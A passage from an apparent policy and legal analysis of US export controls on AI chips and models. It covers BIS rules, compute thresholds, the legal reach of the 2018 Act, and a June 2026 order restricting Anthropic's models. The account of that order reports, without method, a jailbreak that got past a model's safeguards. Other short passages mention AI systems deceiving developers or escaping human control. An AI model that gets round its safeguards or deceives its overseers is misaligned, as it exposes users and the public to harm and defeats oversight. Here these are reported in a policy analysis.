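On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised to rescind the rule formally and issue a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). BIS took 18 months to fulfil that promise, and the conditions for approved data centres were still in the published regulations in August 2026.

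The Diffusion Rule's leftover text caused trouble. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains that the rule had moved part of the headquarters test, which dated from 2023 and was central to the controls on China, to a different section of the EAR. Part of the test was therefore in a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had declined to enforce. In May 2026, BIS had to issue its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) to remind exporters that the test still applied.

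### The draft of March 2026

After dropping the first worldwide scheme, the Trump administration considered another. On 5 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that BIS was weighing licence requirements that depended on how much computing power a buyer wanted. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) summarises reports by Bloomberg, Reuters and Axios of three levels. Purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced light requirements. Above that, a buyer would probably have needed approval from the US government before seeking an export licence. For more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's own government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to make a "matching investment" in American AI.

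Fudan's analysis adds that mid-sized buyers would have had to disclose their tenants and model designs, and to admit American inspectors. The university inferred these details from how BIS usually works, and the press reports don't establish them.

Because its tiers were based on quantity, the draft was closer to a safety regime than the Diffusion Rule had been, but its investment demand had nothing to do with safety. That demand resembled Washington's earlier bargain with the United Arab Emirates, which removed Huawei equipment, accepted American security terms and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in US energy and AI projects over a decade. In 2025, the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to two companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

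Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 per cent after the Bloomberg report, and a White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's position. Saif Khan, who worked on national security in the Biden administration, accepted that the draft could help prevent diversion, but objected that requiring licences worldwide suggested the administration wanted them for "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". The White House budget office recorded the draft as withdrawn on 13 March. Three days later, the Commerce Department opened a programme to help American companies sell packages of chips, models and software abroad.

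### What the November 2026 rule requires

The November 2026 rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council directed BIS to issue, bases its licence requirement on a data centre's customers. An exporter needs a licence to send controlled AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from restricted countries. That threshold is a small fraction of what leading developers use for training. BIS will review these applications case by case, while direct sales of the best chips to the same companies still face a presumption of denial, so renting is easier to license than buying.

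A data centre in Germany with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies and stay under the limit of 12 million TPP. If it rented them another 100, it would exceed the limit, and any supplier that knew this would need a licence to ship controlled chips to the centre, including chips meant for German customers.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new limit notably low, because the Diffusion Rule let exporters ship small orders of more than twice that size without a licence. The firm expects more companies to exceed the new limit than the old one. This prediction is hard to judge because the two limits measure different things. The old limit counted the chips a buyer received, and companies from restricted countries could not use the small-order exemption. The new limit counts only the service those companies receive, so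 a data centre without such customers can grow to any size without reaching it.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among several data centres. BIS totals computing power across sites whose networks let them share resources and balance workloads as one system, even if the connection is purely digital. Companies with many sites now have a reason to separate the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest, as Morrison Foerster suggests.

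**Customer checks.** Exporters must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the duty also covers customers from elsewhere that train models for a Chinese company, take part in training them, or provide models to it. A Singaporean start-up could therefore count towards the limit because of its work for a client in Beijing, so a cautious exporter has to ask what the start-up is training and for whom.

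Most earlier controls applied when a chip changed hands. Under the new rule, a data centre needs BIS's authorisation for chips it already has if it starts to serve restricted companies above the limit, even if it played no part in importing them. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. Lawyers doubt that it has the authority to do this, because it had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the EAR. Data centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt.

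Operators that were already serving restricted companies above the limit must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026. Those that don't may face "future export restrictions". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no answer before the deadline. BIS also claims that an older rule already required a licence where a restricted company was the buyer or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It invites companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about past deals could be challenged.

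The recommender exemption removes the licence requirement if the data centre provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content to users, as online shops and social media do. Systems that generate text, images or software are excluded. The exporter must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the exporter made. This is the one place where a restricted company's use of the chips can free it from the licence requirement, as it might in a safety regime. But BIS relies on the exporter's report of that use, and the rule contradicts itself. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) identifies a passage in BIS's explanation under which operators serving recommender systems may continue for only 90 days before they need a licence.

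### New destinations and monthly reports

The rule also requires licences for controlled AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will reach restricted buyers. Legal 500 puts the total number of destinations that require a licence at about 45. For the five new countries, officials will consider how well each one enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS. The United Arab Emirates keeps the special treatment it received in July 2026. Most shipments there need a licence, with a presumption of approval, but companies on an approved list need none. If other governments tolerate evasion, the Commerce Department may respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA.

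Buyers in the five countries need no licence if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States, but the exporter must report each month's shipments to BIS by the first business day of the next month. According to National Law Review, the report covers the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination and any other users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

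These reports are the closest thing in the controls to the chip register that Belfield wants. Together with licence applications, they should give BIS a record of most new chips entering the five countries and who owns them. But they record little after the sale, and no similar report covers a large cluster in Texas or an ordinary sale to Germany. Malaysia may soon know more than BIS about the chips on its territory. Days before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and their power use, which gives some indication of how heavily the chips are used.

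### What the government kept

The November rule repealed the country groups, the limits per country and company, the small-order exemption, the approved-data-centre programme and the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so a controlled chip remains under American jurisdiction even after a foreign company builds it into a server.

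BIS extended its reach by applying two controls worldwide, the data-centre control and a new licence requirement for foundries and packaging firms that handle powerful chips for designers it has neither approved nor authorised. Designers from many countries outside the main American alliances cannot count as authorised. According to Holland & Knight, these countries include Israel, so an Israeli designer without prior approval faces immediate disruption.

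The conditions on a buyer's own conduct fared much worse. The security standards for approved data centres and for stored model weights are gone, and so is the path by which a company could earn more chips by meeting them. The remaining conditions mostly concern whom a buyer serves. A data centre must know who owns its customers, and the January 2026 terms for sales to China require the Chinese buyer to screen remote users (Federal Register, 2026). A safety regime would need such checks too, but they would not be enough on their own.

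These two cases don't show that allies and chipmakers will defeat every scheme that puts conditions on friendly buyers. A new administration might well have dropped its predecessor's rule even if nobody had protested. The budget office gave no reason for the withdrawal of the March 2026 draft, although the press had reported sharp disagreement inside the White House. Critics of both schemes argued about quotas, market access and American leverage. Neither scheme centred on model evaluations or reports on training runs, so nobody had to say whether they would accept those in return for chips.

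For now, the German data centre could rent all 100,000 of its H100s to a French developer without a licence from BIS. If the developer did no work for companies from restricted countries, BIS would not ask what it was training.

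## Do the control thresholds pick out the buyers a safety regime needs to reach?

The French developer in that German data centre could train a model with 10^26 operations in about five weeks if its 100,000 H100s ran at roughly a third of their peak speed. A run of that size crosses the training thresholds in EU and Californian law. It does not count towards the limit in the November 2026 rule, because BIS includes only hardware a data centre provides to companies from restricted countries.

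Besides nationality, the other reason for the mismatch is that export controls are based on the speed of hardware, while most safety laws are based on the number of calculations used to train a model. A cluster's speed limits the size of the training run it can finish by a given date, but that limit also depends on how long the run lasts and how heavily the chips are used.

The EU AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and requires them to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). The revoked US executive order also used 10^26, but 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The European Commission also uses 10^23. Above that threshold, it counts a model that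 generates language or images as "general-purpose", and the developer takes on some lighter duties.

### From TPP to training operations

For a cluster working with 16-bit numbers, the conversion is

operations in a run = (aggregate TPP ÷ 16) × 10^12 × utilisation × seconds.

Dividing TPP by 16 removes the bit length and leaves trillions of operations per second. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The figures below assume 35 per cent utilisation and a run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

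The 12 million aggregate TPP in the November 2026 rule corresponds to 750,000 trillion operations per second, the peak speed of about 750 H100s. Running at 35 per cent of that speed for 90 days, those chips would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU threshold and a fiftieth of California's.

| Training threshold | H100s needed in 90 days | H100s needed in a year | B300s needed in 90 days | Aggregate TPP needed in 90 days |
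|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 37 | 9 | 16 | 0.6 million |
| 10^25 | 3,700 | 900 | 1,600 | 59 million |
| 10^26 | 37,000 | 9,200 | 16,000 | 590 million |

A buyer with fewer chips can make up for it by training for longer. At the same utilisation, 750 H100s would reach 10^25 in a little over 14 months, though they would need 12 years to reach 10^26. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume in their treaty draft, a 90-day run to 10^25 would need about 2,600 H100s instead of 3,700.

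Using the B300, Nvidia's top chip of 2025, cuts the number of chips by more than half but leaves the aggregate TPP unchanged, because each chip has a higher TPP. A run that uses 8-bit numbers performs twice as many operations as a 16-bit run on the same hardware, so 12 million TPP would yield about 4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. A chip usually has the same TPP in every format, but *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) notes that the B300 is an exception. It performs 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 36,000, and 14,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 56,000. If the higher figure counts, 12 million TPP amounts to about 210 B300s instead of 330, and they would do about a third less 16-bit training.

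### Who falls under one threshold and not the other

A Chinese bank that rented 800 H100s in Malaysia to check payments for fraud would put the data centre over BIS's limit, even though it trained no large model. If it used every chip for one 90-day training run, it would still reach only about a fifth of the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. A Canadian company that owned 5,000 H100s could cross the EU threshold in 67 days, and BIS would have no reason to count its chips. Both thresholds would cover a company from a restricted country only if it rented several thousand chips and trained a large model on them.

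Very small buyers can matter too. If a government revived the American threshold for biological models, a laboratory could cross it by running 37 H100s for 90 days. An export official would see an order for those chips only if it was going somewhere that requires a licence, and its size would not make it stand out.

Thresholds for cluster capacity and training compute can fail to match even within a single policy. The US executive order told cloud providers to report clusters of about 100,000 H100s, but 37,000 would have been enough to complete a reportable training run in 90 days. A provider could therefore have hosted such a run without having to report its cluster, and the government would have depended on the developer to report the run.

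### One list for both purposes

A register of large clusters could serve both export officials and safety regulators if it recorded each cluster's owner, ultimate parent, location, total TPP and main tenants. Export officials would check the parents and tenants, and safety regulators would use the TPP to estimate how soon a cluster could cross a training threshold. BIS's figure of 12 million TPP would work as the register's entry point if it covered everyone's chips, not just those serving restricted companies. At the utilisation assumed above, a cluster below that size would need more than 14 months to reach 10^25 on its own.

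Regulators could also compare developers' reports with the register. The Commission's guidelines require a developer to notify it within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations, or of expecting to, and to explain how it estimated the figure, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025), a report on a trade news site. If a developer declared 8 × 10^24 operations but had access to 20,000 H100s for six months, it could have performed more than ten times that many. The Commission would then know whom to ask for records, though this would not prove the report false, since the chips might have been used to answer customers' questions.

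For rented chips, some of those records already exist, because cloud providers log chip-hours for billing. Ansari's survey of hardware measures describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that providers issue warnings when a customer reaches set fractions of a threshold. At 35 per cent utilisation, 10^25 operations take about 8 million H100-hours, so a provider could issue a warning at 4 million without looking at the customer's code or data. But one provider's billing records do not show what chips the customer owns or rents elsewhere.

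Outsiders can already draw up part of the register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the data centres that house only 15 per cent. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and a government with legal powers should do better. Koopmanschap and Barten agree with Scher and colleagues that sites above about 10,000 H100s are easier to find. A cluster built to reach 10^26 in 90 days would be well above that size. One built to reach 10^25, the EU threshold, in the same time would be well below it, so a register that covered such clusters would rely much more on declarations and sales records.

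### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computing needed for a given ability. If that rate holds, then in about three and a half years 750 H100s running for 90 days will be able to match today's runs of 10^26 operations.

Chips are also getting faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's fastest data-centre chips grew by about 69 per cent a year between 2007 and 2025. Combined with better training methods, this cuts the number of top chips needed for a given result about fivefold each year. A limit on TPP accounts for faster chips, because TPP rises with speed, but neither it nor a limit on training operations accounts for better training methods.

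Some leading models already fall below at least one of the thresholds. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU threshold. Epoch AI's outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold but under the 10^26 in California's SB 53 (Rahman lists both figures). SB 53 would still cover OpenAI if any of its other models had passed 10^26. Even so, a developer's flagship model can fall below the threshold used in several American measures.

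DeepSeek is also the main example in the Chatham House commentary *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), which credits the company's progress to better memory management and model-generated training data. The commentary concludes that chips are no longer a permanent point of control, but it accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. The example is therefore better evidence against relying on any fixed threshold than against controlling chips at all.

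Regulators disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. The computing used for the largest models has doubled roughly every six months, so more developers will cross the EU threshold of 10^25, and a proposal that Ansari cites would raise it to 10^26 with regular reviews. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to watch the leading developers, and the AI Act does aim at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. It makes much less sense if the aim is to stop a particular danger, because the computing needed for a model that can help someone build a biological weapon will fall each year, and a threshold meant to catch that model would have to fall too.

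### What a count of training operations leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks during training and developers adjust it towards the attempts that succeed. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which looks to an outsider like ordinary use of the model. The EU's count of training compute covers pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. On a natural reading it also covers reinforcement learning, but an outsider would need the developer's own logs to tell which attempts were used to adjust the model.

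Reinforcement learning can also start from a model that someone else has published. Scher and colleagues address this with a separate cap of 10^23 operations on further training of existing models. A cluster of 37 H100s could pass that cap in 90 days, and it would be far too small to appear in a register that starts at 750.

Inference, the computing a model uses to answer questions after training, is a larger gap. A developer can get better results without more training by having a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the EU, American and British training thresholds all ignore inference. He suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses inference heavily. This is an illustration, not a measurement, so the size of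 the gap is uncertain.

The export controls have an advantage here because TPP does not depend on what a chip is used for. BIS's limit on rented computing therefore covers a Chinese company that runs a model as well as one that trains it. A register based on TPP would also include clusters used only for inference, so regulators could see how much capacity a developer had to run a model after training it. The register would not help with a published model that many people each run on a few chips.

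Training can also spread over several sites. Rahman cites a study by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov, who concluded that a company could get round the limits of local power grids by joining large data centres into one training run. Their example links 23 centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. BIS already adds up computing power across linked data centres, and a register would need the same rule. Rahman's own modelling suggests that much smaller sites could also share a large run, though less efficiently. He recommends that governments register clusters by memory as well as speed.

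### A filter, or a verdict

Defenders of thresholds argue that a developer can estimate the size of a training run before there is a model to test, which gives a regulator time to ask for a risk assessment. Belfield adds that only a few companies can train at the frontier, and only once or twice a year, so a high threshold affects almost no one else. Ansari criticizes thresholds but would keep them to decide which models deserve a closer look.

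*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues against the control thresholds. It claims that policymakers chose computing power because it was easy to measure, and that they should instead define the frontier by what systems do in real settings. That would be a better test of danger, but a regulator can observe a model's effects only after the developer has trained it and perhaps released it. A safety regime would therefore need both, with thresholds applied at training and tests applied to finished models.

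The EU treats its compute threshold as a starting point. A developer can contest the presumption that its model poses a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of parameters or the size of its data set (Paul Weiss, *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*). Developers and the Commission can therefore correct errors in either direction with some paperwork.

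Crossing an export threshold can mean a refused licence, a heavier consequence than having to report to a safety regulator. If governments used the BIS threshold to decide who should report, a harmless bank would only have to fill in a form. But using the EU threshold to decide who may buy chips could cut off a developer's supply because of a figure that the Commission allows companies to dispute.

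Chatham House would add controls on inference and checks on cloud customers to chip controls, arguing that evading all three is much harder than evading one. Ansari found commercial versions of the underlying technology for 15 of the 20 inference measures he reviewed, but judged none of them adequate against a capable state running the models itself. A regulator would still need to know where the chips were to deal with such a state.

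The US and EU thresholds will also change for separate reasons. BIS is taking comments on the November 2026 rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million limit to be one of the main points of dispute. The Commission can revise the EU figure without a new law. BIS might lower its limit because of smuggling in the same year that the Commission raised the EU figure because the largest models had grown. If the register had its own entry threshold, set in aggregate TPP, neither decision would remove a cluster from it.

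## Can the law behind export controls bind American developers?

A register of every large cluster would have to include those in the United States, and BIS would need legal power to make their owners report. The chip controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress wrote to govern goods and knowledge that pass to foreigners. An AI company in Texas that trains a model on 100,000 chips there falls outside the act.

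### What the 2018 Act reaches

The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines an export as the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner", which includes sending a file over the internet. An item can be a physical product, software or technology, and technology includes the information needed to develop, make or use a product. Besides reexports, the chapter covers in-country transfers, which it defines as changes in an item's user or use within one foreign country. It therefore applies when a Malaysian company sells its chips to a neighbour in Kuala Lumpur, but not when one Texan company sells chips to another.

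The Act also treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. Citizens, permanent residents and some protected groups such as refugees are not foreign persons, but an engineer on a temporary work visa is. If BIS controlled the weights of a company's best model, the company would need a licence before letting that engineer handle them in its own office. This is the Act's strongest control over what an American developer does at home, but it depends entirely on whom the developer employs, so a company with only American staff could do the same work without a licence.

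Some activities of American citizens and companies need a licence even when no item crosses a border. Title 50 of the U.S. Code limits these to activities related to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for chemical-weapon ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS relied on this power in October 2022 to stop Americans from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Training a general-purpose model is not on the list. BIS could argue that the list covers helping someone design a pathogen with such a model, but that would not extend to training the model. Congress can add to the list, as it did in December 2022 with foreign security services.

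The Act lets the Commerce Secretary demand information from Americans only "as is necessary to carry out this subchapter" of the U.S. Code. The Secretary can also attach conditions to licences, as the AI Diffusion Rule did by requiring approved American companies to keep half their computing power in the United States. BIS could therefore question an American cloud company about all its sites when the company applies to ship chips to Malaysia. A general duty on American developers to report training runs would be much harder to defend, because most of the reports would be unrelated to any export.

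### Whether its purposes include accidents

Most of the purposes Congress gave for export controls concern what hostile people might do with American goods. The Act names weapons of mass destruction, threatening military programmes, foreign policy, terrorism, attacks on critical infrastructure and the preservation of American military superiority. The president may use it only to further the objectives it lists. Preventing a terrorist from using a model to make a pathogen easily fits those objectives, but preventing accidents does not, and neither does preventing loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Even the clause on infrastructure covers only activities "undertaken specifically to cause" serious disruption, so a faulty system that shut down a power grid by mistake would probably fall outside it.

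A government that wanted to use the Act to prevent accidents would have to rely on foreign policy or international commitments, which the Act accepts as grounds for control. If the United States joined a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, BIS could, without a new statutory purpose, refuse chips to a country whose developers broke the treaty's safety rules. But BIS would still be controlling only exports, and the treaty would need a separate American law to bind the company in Texas.

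The Act is especially ill-suited to pacing because, when using it, the president must maintain American leadership in science and technology and weigh the effect on the economy. Deliberately slowing American developers would give up some of that leadership, whereas denying chips to their foreign competitors protects it.

### Earlier attempts to go further

In October 2023, President Biden used a different statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to require reports from developers. It lets the president collect information from American industry to judge whether it can meet the needs of national defence. His executive order required companies working on the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. The order defined such models partly by the risk that they might use deception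 to escape human control, which the 2018 Act does not mention.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make these reports routine. American developers would have notified it each quarter if they planned, within six months, to train a model or acquire a cluster above the order's size limits. BIS could then have sent them questions, with 30 days to answer. The Texan company would have had to report, and the hospital group in Shanghai would not. The same office that writes the chip controls would have supervised American developers, but it could only have collected information, not stopped a training run or required a safer model.

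Opponents of the order argued that Congress had passed the 1950 law to secure military supplies and never meant it for continuous oversight of a civilian technology. No court settled the question. BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the duty to report.

BIS had also proposed, in January 2024, that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to make the same checks. BIS relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. It did not finalise that rule before the change of administration either. Even if it had, an American developer could have rented 100,000 H100s from an American provider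 without being reported.

### Whether renting out chips is an export

Identifying cloud customers is a modest step compared with requiring a licence to serve them. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

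The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power disclaimed in those opinions by extending export law to foreigners who use controlled items over a network. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. BIS had lobbied for the bill, which has not become law. In November 2026, BIS went ahead with its remote access rule anyway.

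WilmerHale takes the lobbying as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute. That inference is reasonable but not strong, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they already claim. BIS's better argument is that a change in how chips are used can count as an in-country transfer. Chips in a Malaysian data centre remain under American jurisdiction, and if the owner starts to run them for a Chinese AI company, their use has arguably changed. The owner could answer that it still holds and operates the chips, and that its customer buys a service, which is how BIS had described the business for years.

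Whoever wins that dispute, the power would not extend to American developers. The definition of a transfer covers changes "within the same foreign country", so it does not give BIS authority over a data centre in Virginia. The bill would cover that data centre, but only when a foreigner was using it.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The government's boldest use of the 2018 Act concerned AI models and affected an American developer at home. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected partners. It released Fable 5, the same model with additional safeguards, to the public. On 12 June it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give foreigners access to either model without a licence.

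Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. BIS had used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking tools to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). This one was far broader, covering any destination and any "'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg story carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

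Lutnick cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might serve military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Neither obviously justified a ban that also covered civilians in countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

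Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the models were dangerous. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side in public, as Rozenshtein reports. According to Sacks, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws found this way were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models.

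In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he said assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, and that BIS had not needed the interdepartmental review that licence applications go through. The government published no test results at the time, so outsiders could not judge whether the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks claimed. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing it down, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its view.

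Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, with Spencer Fane as its law firm. The European Commission warned that such controls "should not be discriminatory", as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

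Some customers looked for other suppliers. AI Central's *Tug-of-War*, a newsletter article, reports that Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all its traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek during the ban. It adds that Chinese models' share of American firms' use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from about 11 per cent to more than 30 per cent. But the 11 per cent figure dates from before February, four months before the order, and Chinese models were also much cheaper, so the order may have caused only a small part of the increase.

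The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He said officials had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he withdrew the rest of it, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

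According to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, which cites Reuters, Anthropic promised in return to detect and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models. Spencer Fane adds that Anthropic agreed to give the government early access to new models for evaluation. Anthropic also trained a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time, and CAISI tested the safeguards. A safety regime might impose the same conditions, and the government used its export power to obtain them in under three weeks, even for models that did not yet exist.

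But the government had published no standard that Anthropic had failed or that another company could try to meet. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the order if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but set no criteria for doing so. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, had asked whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them all in the same way, and whether officials had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act prescribes for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

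The threat now extends to other developers. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the White House's request. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that offered developers a voluntary route for sharing models with the government before release and stated expressly that it created no mandatory licence. Kessler told the House committee in July that BIS had "tools at our disposal" against companies that did not follow this route. A voluntary scheme enforced in that way is in practice a licensing system, but one without published rules that a company could use to check whether it had complied.

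Nobody knows whether the order would have survived in court. Spencer Fane reports that Legion dropped its case once access returned. The 2018 Act also exempts BIS from most of the usual rules for court review of agencies, so a challenger has to show that BIS went beyond the statute.

Rozenshtein thinks the government had a plausible case, and he distinguishes three things it might control. Model weights fit the law most easily because they are the technology itself, but users of an online model never receive them. A control on weights would mostly have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from their work, including some of the people needed to fix the jailbreak. Dangerous answers might count as technology if they contained information necessary to build or use a controlled item, such as a cyber weapon. Lutnick restricted access to a running model, which is the hardest of the three to fit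 under the law.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access is probably not an export, because a release has to reveal the technology and a user who only reads the model's replies never sees its weights or design. The government could answer that rivals "distil" models by asking them millions of questions and training their own on the replies. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from ordinary software, yet BIS does not count giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a release. The comparison is good but imperfect, because distillation may be cheaper and more complete than reconstructing source code.

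The essay is less convincing when it says that export controls lack the protection for "informational materials" that limits emergency sanctions. The 2018 Act applies the same limit to export controls, with narrow exceptions, as another section of the U.S. Code shows. Legion raised this point in its complaint.

Even if the order was lawful, it affected Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. The order would not have restricted a developer that used a dangerous model only inside its own laboratory, with American staff. That is a serious weakness in guarding against loss of control, which could begin in a laboratory before the model is released.

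### Laws that bind developers directly

Congress has also considered using export law to favour American AI companies. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final text in December 2025. BIS put a similar condition on H200 sales to China a month later. The GAIN AI Act would have given the Texan company priority over those foreign buyers without requiring it to test a model. It would therefore have directed more chips to the buyers whose training runs a safety regime would most need to monitor.

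The duties on American developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies regardless of where a chip or customer is. Developers above its training threshold must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. These incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the order to Anthropic could not have reached. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure, and neither requires developers to get state approval before training or releasing a model.

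A federal law could go further. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new draft would override only state laws weaker than itself, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the start of December. As Politico describes it, the draft would not cap training or require a licence for release.

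### Does exempting American firms ruin a safety regime?

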